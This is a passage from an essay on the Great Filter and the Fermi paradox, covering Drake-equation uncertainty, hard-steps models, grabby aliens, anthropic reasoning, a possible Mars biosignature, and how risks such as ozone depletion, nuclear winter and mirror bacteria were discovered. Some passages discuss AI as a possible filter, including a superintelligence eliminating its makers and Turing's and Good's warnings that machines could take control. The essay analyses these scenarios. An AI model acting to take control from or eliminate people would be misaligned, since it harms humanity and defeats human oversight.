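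The astronomer Michael Garrett defends AI as the filter on different grounds in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He argues that AI advances much faster than space travel in every civilization, so civilizations meet it while they still live on one planet. Even before AI becomes superintelligent, rival groups will build it into their weapons, and it may start a nuclear war that destroys people and machines together. He suggests that civilizations therefore last only 100 to 200 years after they begin to broadcast. On his optimistic assumptions, a new one appears in the galaxy about once a century, so only one or two would exist at any time, and it would not be surprising that radio searches had missed them.

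But a short typical lifetime isn't enough. At one per century, the galaxy would have produced 50 million civilizations in the last five billion years, and practically every one must have failed to spread. If just one in a million had lasted for a billion years, the average lifetime would have been 1,000 years longer. Garrett grants that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy, so his explanation requires that the machines nearly always perish too. A nuclear war in the early stages might destroy them, but a superintelligence that had deliberately eliminated its makers would presumably have taken care to survive. Wilman and colleagues likewise think it is much more speculative that such an AI would threaten itself.

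Ivliev concludes that the filter must act before a civilization has self-sustaining, AI-run industry in space, because after that at least some expansion would take so few resources and be so useful that not everyone would refuse it. He is answering the astronomer Sergey Popov, who argued in 2026 that rational AI advisers might see no point in settling the galaxy. But Ivliev expects the expansion to be quiet, with small probes and archives instead of giant structures around stars. This weakens the case against AI as the filter as much as it weakens the rest of the argument, since quiet machines could be nearby without our noticing. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, calls the search for alien artefacts in our solar system much neglected, and suggests looking for the isotopes that old nuclear reactors would have left on the Moon.

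### Why would nobody have escaped it?

If the filter is a threat ahead of us, the civilizations that met it were presumably no more foolish than we are, and some of them must have tried to protect themselves. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the programme of precautions described earlier, argues in *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012) that if almost every civilization fails, the strategies civilizations commonly adopt almost never work, and our having adopted one is evidence that it won't work either. He compares our position to that of a man in an old story who meets Death in Damascus and flees overnight to Aleppo, where Death was already due to meet him.

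Suppose that, out of a million civilizations, half adopt the same precaution. If it saved even 1 percent of them, there would be 5,000 survivors, so the empty sky would show that it is practically useless. But if only one of the million adopted a precaution, it could work perfectly and leave a single survivor, so we could infer very little about it from the empty sky. Shulman therefore thinks we would need to be very confident that our strategy was highly unusual, as well as good on its merits. Knowing about the Great Filter would not make it unusual enough, because any civilization with telescopes and some arithmetic could work that out.

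The same reasoning applies to recognizing the threat. If 1 percent of a million civilizations recognized it in time and one in ten of those could avoid it, 1,000 would survive. For only one to survive, the share that recognize it multiplied by the share of those that can avoid it must be about one in a million, which would be the case if each share were one in a thousand. A threat that destroys nearly every civilization must therefore be one that very few recognize in time, or that very few of those can avoid, or both.

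Most technologies cause small accidents before large ones, which gives people a chance to learn. A universal threat that struck without warning would have to have no small version, or do no visible harm until it was everywhere, and the science that could reveal it would have to come too late. Nuclear winter was hidden in this way for a time, but scientists on Earth described it before a nuclear war could cause it. For a hidden threat to be universal, virtually every civilization would have to miss it, including those more careful than ours.

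Armstrong suggests a way to look for candidates, using a hypothetical case in which experts put the total risk of a fatal nuclear war at 10 percent. One new paper then lowers the figure to 5 percent by adding important facts that everyone had overlooked, and another raises it to 20 percent with an excellent model and a great deal of data. The first paper should do more to make us suspect that nuclear war is the filter, even though it lowers the estimate. A filter needs a risk of about 99.99 percent, far above all of these figures, so nuclear war could be the filter only if the estimates are badly wrong. The first paper gives more reason to suspect such an error, because it shows that experts have been missing key facts and may be missing more. On this reasoning, biotechnology is a better candidate than asteroids, and a threat that nobody has estimated is better still. Hanson reached a similar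 point in 2010 after going through Bostrom's survey of risks. He wrote that either the whole filter is behind us or one of the remaining risks, "or something not listed", is much worse than it seems.

If each of a million civilizations had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of noticing a danger, about 1,000 would notice it. But their chances may not be independent, because they all study the same physics and chemistry, and some discoveries depend on others wherever they are made. If the danger leaves no trace until someone triggers it, the cleverest species has no more evidence of it than the rest. It is credible that all of them would miss a fact about nature, but less credible that all would make the same mistake of judgment, because they would surely differ in how cautious they were, how long their members lived and how fast they adopted new technology.

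If civilizations see the threat and still fail to avoid it, the most likely reason is their incentives. Garrett expects every civilization to contain competing groups that race to use AI and evade whatever rules they agree on. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes a much slower danger, depopulation. A society could watch its population fall for generations and be unable to reverse the decline. Its machines, which Dougan thinks will never be conscious, would stop working once their makers were gone. Hanson's general view of evolution, from 1998, suggests a reply. Creatures whose purposes lead them to reproduce more end up dominating the future, so even a small group that kept having large families would eventually replace the rest.

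Evolution also supports Garrett's argument. If natural selection produces intelligent life everywhere, most civilizations probably begin as competing groups, and the free riding that discourages countries on Earth from paying for safety would be common elsewhere. But a few would presumably unite under one government before they built the dangerous technology, and if even one in a thousand did so and avoided it, a million civilizations would leave a thousand survivors. Hanson's second kind of disaster might befall some of these, since a government strong enough to stop a race might also be strong enough to forbid anyone to leave. Together, the two dangers would still have to account for almost every civilization.

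Armstrong does not accept that all precautions are hopeless. He points out that the people who run the world today do not take the Great Filter seriously. If such people are hard to persuade, a civilization that persuaded them would be unusual in the way Shulman requires. Its success would also be some evidence that the improbable steps were in its past, as is anything a civilization does that would be very unlikely if a filter lay ahead.

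## Is there evidence that such a threat exists?

The main evidence for a universal threat is that we have found no sign of other civilizations. This counts as evidence only if many civilizations have reached our stage of development, since otherwise there were hardly any for the threat to destroy.

Suppose that either a million other civilizations have reached our stage or none has. Suppose also that either a universal threat exists, which fewer than one civilization in a billion survives, or it doesn't, and half of all civilizations go on to expand visibly. An empty sky rules out only one of the four combinations, a million civilizations and no threat. Let t be the probability that someone gave to the threat before looking up, and c the probability they gave to the million civilizations. If they thought the two questions were unrelated, the probability of the threat afterwards is

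t / (t + (1 − t)(1 − c)).

The table gives the result for someone who began by giving the threat a 1 percent chance.

| Probability that civilizations are common (c) | Probability of a universal threat after seeing an empty sky |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

Someone who was almost certain that we should see many other civilizations has to conclude from seeing none that something destroys nearly all of them, but someone who thought the odds were even has learned very little. The formula ignores civilizations that survive without becoming visible, and allowing for them would lower every figure in the second column.

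### How sure can anyone be that others exist?

Astronomers usually estimate the number of civilizations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the share of habitable planets where life begins, the share of those where intelligence evolves, the share of intelligent species that become detectable, and the number of years they stay detectable. Published results for our galaxy range from 0.0003 civilizations to 100 million, and most are above 100. The conflict between the high estimates and the lack of any detected civilization is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues in 1950 where everybody was.

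Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor in an estimate of how many civilizations exist. Their toy example has nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2, which multiply to give the chance of a civilization at any one star. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each factor makes that chance one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we would then expect 100 civilizations, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 in 10^44. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, about 21 percent of galaxies are empty. The average is still 100 civilizations because some galaxies have far more, while in others several factors are small at once and the product is tiny.

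They then applied this to the real equation in two ways. First, they repeatedly drew each factor at random from the published estimates and multiplied the results. The average was 53 million civilizations in the galaxy, but in 30 percent of cases the expected number was below one, which they treat as our being alone in the galaxy. In 10 percent of cases it was so low that we would be alone in the observable universe.

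For the second calculation they set the ranges themselves. The range for the origin of life is by far the widest, because nobody knows how often lifeless chemistry produces something that can reproduce and evolve. They set its median at one origin per habitable planet, which is optimistic, but gave it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The calculation produced an average of 27 million civilizations and a median of 0.32. The table shows how the chance that we are alone changes with what we infer from seeing no sign of other civilizations.

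| Evidence taken into account | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization around 1,000 stars searched | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilization in 100,000 galaxies surveyed | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Searches for alien signals provide little evidence either way, because they have covered so little. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, remark that most people who run these searches don't find their lack of success puzzling. If interstellar settlement is feasible, the absence of alien settlers is much stronger evidence.

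Sandberg and colleagues also found that the silence mostly lowers estimates of whichever factors were most uncertain to begin with. Depending on the evidence used, the median estimate for the share of planets on which life begins falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37. The median estimate for how long civilizations remain detectable falls by a factor of two at most. They conclude that the silence is very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct.

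That conclusion depends on the standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, which gives about a 39 percent chance that life begins on fewer than one habitable planet in 10^14. With a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude, the chance would be 0.3 percent, and seeing no sign of alien life would be surprising again. The wide range seems defensible because no one has ever seen life begin, and the published estimates by themselves still gave a 30 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

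I find a different assumption harder to accept.

Sandberg and colleagues assume that at least one in a hundred intelligent species becomes detectable, which largely rules out a threat that stops all but one in a million. They acknowledge that their result could change if this fraction were radically uncertain, and the possibility of a universal threat that no one has conceived is a reason to think it is.

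### Were the steps behind us hard?

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligent life is rare, based on the timing of human evolution. Humans appeared about five billion years into the Sun's expected life of ten billion. Carter asked how long intelligence would typically take to evolve if stars never died. If the answer were much less than ten billion years, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it were about ten billion, the match would be a strange coincidence, since evolution and the lifetime of a star seem unrelated. If it were much more, most planets would never produce observers, and the few that did would mostly do so late, as ours did. Carter chose the third answer and inferred that our ancestors had passed one or two "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a star's lifetime.

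Later writers have proposed more hard steps. According to Mills and colleagues, the most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. A planet's chance of having passed n hard steps by time t rises as t^n, and planets that succeed do so, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way through their habitable period, which is halfway for one step and 80 percent for four. Newer models give life on Earth only another one to two billion years, which puts us 70 to 80 percent of the way through, so a larger number of steps fits the timing better. Hard steps should also be spread fairly evenly over time. The gaps between the five candidates average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is two to three times the shortest.

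We can't tell from the timing how hard the steps were. Suppose there are five, and each takes on average ten times as long as a planet stays habitable. About one planet in 13 million would pass all five in time, which is nearly 8,000 in a galaxy with 100 billion suitable planets. If each step instead takes 10,000 times as long as a planet stays habitable, only about one planet in 10^22 would succeed, or roughly one in the observable universe. On the planets that succeed, the steps would be spaced in much the same way in both cases. So even if Carter's whole argument is correct, we still can't tell from it whether the filter is behind us.

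Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They think Carter dismissed the first answer too quickly, because the early Earth may have been unfit for complex cells, animals or people. If each had to wait for the right conditions, such as enough oxygen in the air, humans came late because the Earth wasn't suitable for them earlier.

The usual evidence that a step was improbable is that it happened only once, but Mills and colleagues offer other explanations. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without a trace. For example, biologists long believed that only one lineage had turned captured bacteria into the bodies that plants and algae use for photosynthesis, until they found that the ancestors of an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, did something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died a billion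 years earlier, no fossil hunter would have recognized what they were. In other cases, the first lineage to take a step may have occupied all the available space or changed the planet so that no other could follow. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for instance, destroyed the kind of atmosphere in which life began.

They claim only to have a testable alternative to Carter's argument, not to have refuted it. If they are right, c in the formula above should be higher, and the empty sky becomes more worrying. They conclude instead that the Great Filter is in doubt because it depends on hard steps. But the argument for a filter requires only one improbable step somewhere, and if none is behind us, any that exists must be ahead. Their better defence is that astronomers have searched too little for the silence to need explaining. The right conditions may also take longer to arrive on most planets than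 their stars last, which would make intelligent life rare for geological rather than biological reasons.

### Are we unusually early?

If there were several hard steps, it is odd that we exist so early. A planet that stays habitable ten times as long as the Earth has a million times the chance of passing six hard steps. Small stars burn for far longer than the Sun, so most advanced life should appear around them in the distant future. Hanson, Martin and colleagues calculate in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) that more than 99 percent of advanced life would appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

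Hanson and colleagues explain why we appeared so early by proposing a deadline. They suppose that some civilizations are "loud", meaning that they expand at a steady rate, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent new civilizations from arising there. Once loud civilizations have filled the universe, nobody like us can appear, so anyone like us must appear early. The model has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from the Earth's history. They estimate how often loud civilizations arise by assuming that we appeared at a typical time for one, and how fast they expand from the fact that we see none. Slow expansion would leave large altered regions in our sky, whereas a fast-expanding civilization would reach us soon after its light did.

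On these assumptions, loud civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. We see none because anyone who could see one easily would probably already be inside its territory. The sky could therefore look empty without a universal threat, even with many other civilizations in the universe.

The model is less reassuring about quiet civilizations, which don't expand. Loud civilizations, which do, are so rare that each will eventually control at least 100,000 galaxies. If every loud civilization starts out quiet, and quiet civilizations are common enough that even one other has existed in our galaxy, then fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations ever becomes loud. A signal from another civilization in our galaxy would therefore be bad news about our own prospects.

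All of this assumes hard steps, which Mills and colleagues dispute. Our early arrival is also surprising only if planets around small stars can support advanced life. Such planets are often tidally locked, with one side always facing their star. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) notes that under the hard-steps model we would be much less likely to orbit a yellow star like the Sun, unless tidally locked planets are uninhabitable. If they are, much of the expected future life would never arise, and our early arrival would be less unusual. The model also assumes that expansion is easy to see, whereas Ivliev expects it to be quiet.

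### Does our own existence count as evidence?

In *SIA doomsday*, Katja Grace (2010) argues for a filter ahead without relying on information about cells or stars. She starts from the self-indication assumption, which holds that you should give a possible world more weight the more observers it contains who could be you. Suppose someone tosses a coin and creates one person if it lands heads and a million if it lands tails. Under the self-indication assumption, each person created, knowing only this, should be a million times more confident of tails than of heads.

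If the filter is ahead of us, many civilizations reach our stage and most of them fail later, whereas few reach it if the filter is behind us. The assumption therefore strongly favours a filter ahead. In the example at the start of this section, it raises the probability that civilizations are common from 50 percent to about 99.9999 percent. The empty sky then raises the probability of a universal threat from 1 percent to 99.99 percent, compared with 2 percent without the assumption. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* notes that the same assumption defeats the reassurance in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, because it nearly rules out the possibility that life hardly ever begins.

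Bostrom reasons differently in his 2008 essay. He argues that, because of the observation selection effect, our existence doesn't favour the theory that intelligent life is common over the theory that it is extremely rare, as long as the universe is big enough for it to have evolved somewhere. On that view, c stays at 50 percent.

The best-known objection to Grace's assumption is that it makes people absurdly confident about matters they haven't investigated. If one theory of physics implies a trillion times as many observers as another, a philosopher who accepts the assumption can be almost certain that the first theory is true and conclude that physicists don't need to test it.

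The main rival is the self-sampling assumption, which uses proportions instead of totals. According to *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, it favours worlds in which the people you might be make up a larger share of everyone. It also gives reason for concern, because it favours short futures, as in Leslie's doomsday argument. Grace later tested three such principles in a thesis, whose abstract appears in Synthetic Zero's *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015). She writes that at most one of the three can be correct, but that all of them imply a greater risk of extinction than people otherwise think, although the self-sampling assumption gives different results under some conditions.

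Even someone who accepts the self-indication assumption may not have to expect a catastrophe. A civilization that survived could simulate vast numbers of people with experiences like ours, and under the assumption, they would count too. Including them might favour a world in which some civilizations survive and we are simulated. A commenter on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, a post about the model of loud civilizations, reports that the assumption no longer implies doom once the calculation includes such simulations. Some readers will see this as another reason to distrust the assumption. The filter ahead may also be the difficulty of interstellar travel rather than a catastrophe.

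### What would life on Mars change?

Bostrom hopes that Mars is sterile because a second, independent origin of life in our solar system would suggest that life begins easily. Life on Earth can't show this, since every observer finds life on their own planet, but Mars could have turned out either way. The more complex the life found there, the more steps in our past it would rule out as possible filters, and Bostrom thinks the fossil of something like a vertebrate would be the worst news ever printed.

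The nearest thing to such a discovery is far simpler. In July 2024 NASA's Perseverance rover drilled a core, called Sapphire Canyon, from a mudstone in a valley where a river flowed more than three billion years ago. The rock has pale spots with dark rims, up to a millimetre across. Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues reported in *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars* (September 2025) that the rims probably contain an iron phosphate and the centres an iron sulfide, in mudstone that also contains organic carbon. On Earth, microbes can produce both minerals when they consume organic matter using iron and sulfate instead of oxygen.

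The team then considered whether chemistry could have produced these features without life. Some organic compounds can convert the iron at 10 to 80 degrees Celsius, though nobody knows whether the rock contains the right ones. The sulfur is harder to explain this way. Without microbes, sulfate and organic matter react extremely slowly below 150 to 200 degrees, and the rock shows no clear sign of such heat. Volcanic gas could have supplied the sulfide, but the rover had found no source of it nearby. Hurowitz and colleagues call the spots a "potential biosignature", meaning a feature that could be biological but needs more data before anyone decides. Katie Stack Morgan, the mission's project scientist, said in JPL's *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025) that non-biological explanations were less likely but that "we cannot rule them out".

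Little has changed since. In June 2026 scientists reported hundreds of detections of organic material in two mudstones from the same area. *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?* (Gohd, 2026) describes these as strengthening the case for past life. But *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* (Inyama, 2026) explains that ordinary chemistry could also have made the molecules, and that only samples brought to Earth can settle the question.

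The core is still inside the rover. NASA ended its programme to collect the samples in 2025, after the estimated cost reached $11 billion. According to Marcia Smith's *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (2026), a team will spend 2027 looking for alternatives. China plans to launch its own mission in 2028 and bring back samples in 2031, but from different rocks.

Bostrom's argument requires life to have begun separately on Mars, and proof that microbes made the spots would not show that it did. Impacts have knocked pieces of Mars into space, and some have landed on Earth as meteorites. If microbes once travelled between the planets inside one, life on both would have a single origin, which could still be extraordinarily improbable. A Martian organism with a different genetic chemistry from ours would point to a second origin. But a rock more than three billion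 years old is unlikely to have preserved genetic molecules, so scientists might confirm that Mars once had life and still not know whether it was related to us.

For now, the spots should hardly change anyone's estimate of a universal threat. Suppose there is a one in five chance that microbes made them, and an even chance that any such microbes had a separate origin. Suppose also that a second origin would raise c from 50 to 75 percent. Averaging over these possibilities gives a c of 52.5 percent, which raises the probability of a universal threat from 2.0 to 2.1 percent. A confirmed second origin would raise it to 3.9 percent. Confirmation would matter far more to someone who thinks, as Sandberg and colleagues do, that the origin of life is the most likely place for the filter. If it raised that person's c to 99 percent, the probability of a universal threat would be about 50 percent.

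## How were the threats now on the list first noticed?

In *The Precipice*, Ord imagines asking the scientific establishment of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. He thinks it would have missed most of the risks in his book, especially those caused by humans. MichaelDickens (2020), in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, quotes the passage and Ord's supporting footnote. Physicists discovered fission only in 1938, genetic engineering dates from the 1960s, and scientists did not seriously discuss artificial intelligence until the 1950s. The idea that human carbon dioxide emissions could warm the planet goes back to 1896 but began to gain support only in the 1960s.

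If the best-informed people of 1930 would have missed most of the threats now on the list, an equally well-informed panel today might miss just as much. It is therefore worth checking what people had published by 1930.

### What was in print by 1930

Scientists and writers had already described several of these dangers in the early twentieth century. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience of British army engineers that anyone who learned to release the energy in atoms would have a weapon that could destroy the Earth. H. G. Wells drew on Soddy's work for *The World Set Free* (1914), a novel about a war fought with "atomic bombs". Francis Aston, in his 1922 Nobel lecture, mentioned the remote possibility that an experiment to turn hydrogen into helium would get out of control and consume all the hydrogen on Earth. In a 1924 magazine article, Winston Churchill wrote about bombs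 the size of an orange that could destroy a town, and about diseases that armies might deliberately spread among people and livestock. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", has robots killing every human but one.

Ord is probably right about what an official panel would have written down. But its members would have left out some of these dangers because they seemed like fiction, even though Soddy and Aston were both Nobel laureates. A panel willing to include every danger described in print would also have listed many that never materialized. For example, many respected biologists of the time feared that humanity was degenerating because the wrong people were having children.

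The speculation wasn't useless, either. The physicist Leo Szilard read Wells's novel in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction a year later.

It seems that no one in 1930 could have imagined two of the dangers in this section, damage to the ozone layer and nuclear winter. Ozone damage was just becoming possible. In April of that year, the American chemist Thomas Midgley demonstrated a new refrigerant, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), to his colleagues by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. It replaced gases that were poisonous or flammable.

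### Dangers that had already arrived

CFCs hardly react with anything, and for forty years this seemed purely an advantage. In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock sailed to the Antarctic and back with a very sensitive detector he had invented, and found traces of a CFC in the air throughout the voyage. He thought the gas would be useful for tracking the movement of air, and he and his co-authors wrote in their 1973 paper that such compounds posed "no conceivable hazard".

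Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, had heard about Lovelock's measurements and wondered what became of the gas. In late 1973 he and Mario Molina, who had just joined his laboratory, began to investigate. They found that nothing would destroy CFCs until they drifted into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could then destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Rowland and Molina published this in 1974, 44 years after Midgley's demonstration.

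Even then, nobody predicted the ozone hole. Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in 1985 that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. The Survey had been taking the same measurements there since the 1950s, for reasons unrelated to the chemicals used in refrigerators. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

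The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Rowland and Molina, said in his 1995 lecture that humanity had been extremely lucky. Industry could have based similar products on bromine instead of chlorine, and bromine is about a hundred times as destructive to ozone, atom for atom. An ozone hole might then have appeared everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before chemists knew enough to explain it. John Leslie also had the ozone hole in mind when he warned in *The End of the World* of a severe risk from "something-we-know-not-what". A commenter quotes the passage beneath MichaelDickens's post.

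The discovery that an asteroid could cause a mass extinction was even more accidental. People had long speculated about collisions. Edmond Halley suggested in 1694 that a comet had caused the biblical Flood, and Pierre-Simon Laplace described the effects of such an impact a century later. But there was no good evidence that one had ever killed off whole groups of species. In the late 1970s the geologist Walter Alvarez was studying a thin layer of clay near Gubbio, in Italy, that dated from the time when the dinosaurs disappeared, and he wanted to know how long it had taken to form. His father, the physicist Luis Alvarez, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but arrives in dust from space at a fairly steady rate, so that more iridium would mean more time. They found about thirty times the normal amount, far too much for a slow fall of dust, and in 1980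 they and two chemists proposed that an asteroid about ten kilometres across had hit the Earth.

The idea of nuclear winter came out of both these lines of research. In 1982 Crutzen and John Birks were writing an article for the Swedish journal *Ambio* on the atmosphere after a nuclear war. They expected to write mainly about ozone, but realized that burning forests and oil would produce enough smoke to darken the sky. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three others calculated the effect on the climate, using models that members of the group had developed for volcanic dust, dust storms on Mars and the Alvarez impact.

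A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had studied the worldwide consequences of a large nuclear war in 1975, but it concentrated on ozone, concluded that dust would do little to the climate, and missed the importance of smoke. Arsenals were probably large enough to cause a nuclear winter by the late 1950s, about 25 years before scientists discovered the possibility. MichaelDickens counts almost forty years from the first bombs, but the few that existed in 1945 couldn't have caused a nuclear winter.

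Global warming had the longest delay between a correct description and general alarm. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated the effect of carbon dioxide on temperature in 1896 to explain the ice ages, and he thought a warmer climate would be pleasant. Torres (2015), in *We May be Systematically Underestimating the Probability of Annihilation*, recounts that city dwellers later welcomed the car as a solution to the filth that horses left in the streets. A reader of Arrhenius could have connected cars with the climate, but climate science was not yet good enough to show that the connection mattered.

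### Alarms that came to nothing

The physicists who designed the atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere before they had built one. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of a nuclear explosion would make the nitrogen in the air fuse, in a reaction that would spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, wrote up the full argument against it in August 1946, a year after the first test. They found that the burning air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it, but recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

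They were right about the air. But in 1954, physicists at the same laboratory expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about six megatons, and it yielded fifteen. They had misjudged a different reaction, assuming that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

In 1999 a reader of *Scientific American* asked whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven, near New York, might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but he mentioned strangelets as a more plausible, though still very unlikely, danger. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks. Some physicists thought that strangelets might be more stable than ordinary matter and convert whatever they touched. Newspapers reported the story, and the laboratory's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the risk. They pointed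 out that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. The collider started up in 2000 without harming anyone.

People in 1945 feared something impossible. Torres suggests that physicists might still be making the opposite mistake with colliders, feeling safe because the theory that would reveal the danger doesn't exist yet. The argument about the Moon is a fairly good answer because it doesn't depend on knowing the mechanism. If such collisions could start a disaster, even one nobody has described, cosmic rays should already have started it on the Moon. The comparison isn't exact, since fragments from a cosmic-ray collision fly off at great speed, while some fragments from a collider could be almost at rest.

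Self-replicating nanomachines are a less clear-cut false alarm. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed building machines from individual molecules. He warned that artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones and reduce the living world to dust, an outcome he called "gray goo". In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturing at the molecular scale would not require free-living replicators, so such a disaster could result only from a deliberate and difficult project. Most people stopped expecting anyone to build these machines, but no one has proved them impossible.

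### Machines that take control

Alan Turing and I. J. Good, wartime codebreakers who had worked together, both described how people could lose control to machines long before any machine was capable of taking it. In a 1951 talk in Manchester, Turing said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human abilities, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. He credited the idea to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. In 1965, Good went further, arguing that a machine more intelligent than any human could design a still better one, so the first would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

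Both men were thinking about what computers might become, not searching for threats, and the danger seemed to them an obvious consequence. Very few people did any research on the problem until this century, decades after the two men had warned of it.

### How biologists turned against mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are the most recent major addition to the list, and the people who added them have described in detail how it happened. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, all of these would be reversed. Evolution cannot produce one because it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once.

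In February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to propose daring projects for the US National Science Foundation (Ornes, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, 2026). They were enthusiastic about mirror bacteria, which might produce drugs that the immune system would leave alone and teach biologists about the origin of life. Another motive, says Jack Szostak, a chemist who studies that origin, is that scientists enjoy a challenge (Harvard Magazine, *The Dangers of Mirror Life*, 2025). In 2019 the Foundation made two awards, worth nearly $4 million, for designing and building mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Public bodies in China and Europe also funded work on mirror biology.

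By then the warning was 27 years old. A team had announced the first mirror-image protein in 1992, and chemists at Purdue University had responded in *Science* that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life". They advised anyone planning to make life to consider this first (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). A *Wired* article repeated the warning in 2010. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told Ornes that biologists did not take it seriously because making a mirror microbe seemed so remote. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute and attended the 2019 meeting, says the chemists and biologists involved did not realize how much progress the others had made. Nobody at the meeting was an expert on immunity or infectious disease.

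The charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, revived the concern. It had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and a staff member suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study this and other risks. Esvelt had already argued for strict limits on one of his own inventions, a technique for spreading genetic changes through wild populations. The more he read about mirror life, the more it worried him. In February 2022 he explained his reasoning to Relman over dinner near Washington, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't, and neither could the leading ecologists, immunologists and microbiologists he asked afterward. He says that something about the idea was new to every one of them.

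In late 2023 a larger group, including Szostak, began to treat the danger as a hypothesis and asked experts to refute it. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape and he saw no reason why a mirror shape would be different. Then he considered the earlier steps in an immune response, in which cells detect an invader with receptors. These receptors are also left- or right-handed, and might not detect a mirror bacterium at all. When Relman and a scientist from Open Philanthropy first explained the danger to Glass in early 2024, he thought it couldn't be real. As they went through the objections, he began to feel ill, because he saw that his work of the past twenty years might be helping to make such a catastrophe possible.

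*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) set out the group's conclusions in *Science* that December, alongside a 299-page technical report. Most of the 38 authors had begun as sceptics, and some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria. They concluded that such bacteria would probably evade many immune defences in people, animals and plants, and also the viruses and many of the other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Laboratory safeguards might fail through accident, evolution or misuse, and no treatment could reach whole ecosystems. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary, and that funders refuse to fund attempts. They wanted most research on mirror molecules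 to continue, since these may be useful as drugs.

Kate Adamala, the first author, had shared one of the 2019 grants. Scientists who argue against their own projects are unlikely to be exaggerating to help their careers, but they can still be wrong. Their evidence is also indirect. Researchers have found that mirror proteins often fail to provoke the usual antibodies, but nobody can test how a whole mirror bacterium would behave without making one.

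### What scientists and funders did next

Participants at a biotechnology conference at Asilomar, in California, signed a statement in 2025 against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it poses no severe risk. Geneticists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on limits for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, said they would not support work towards a mirror organism. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

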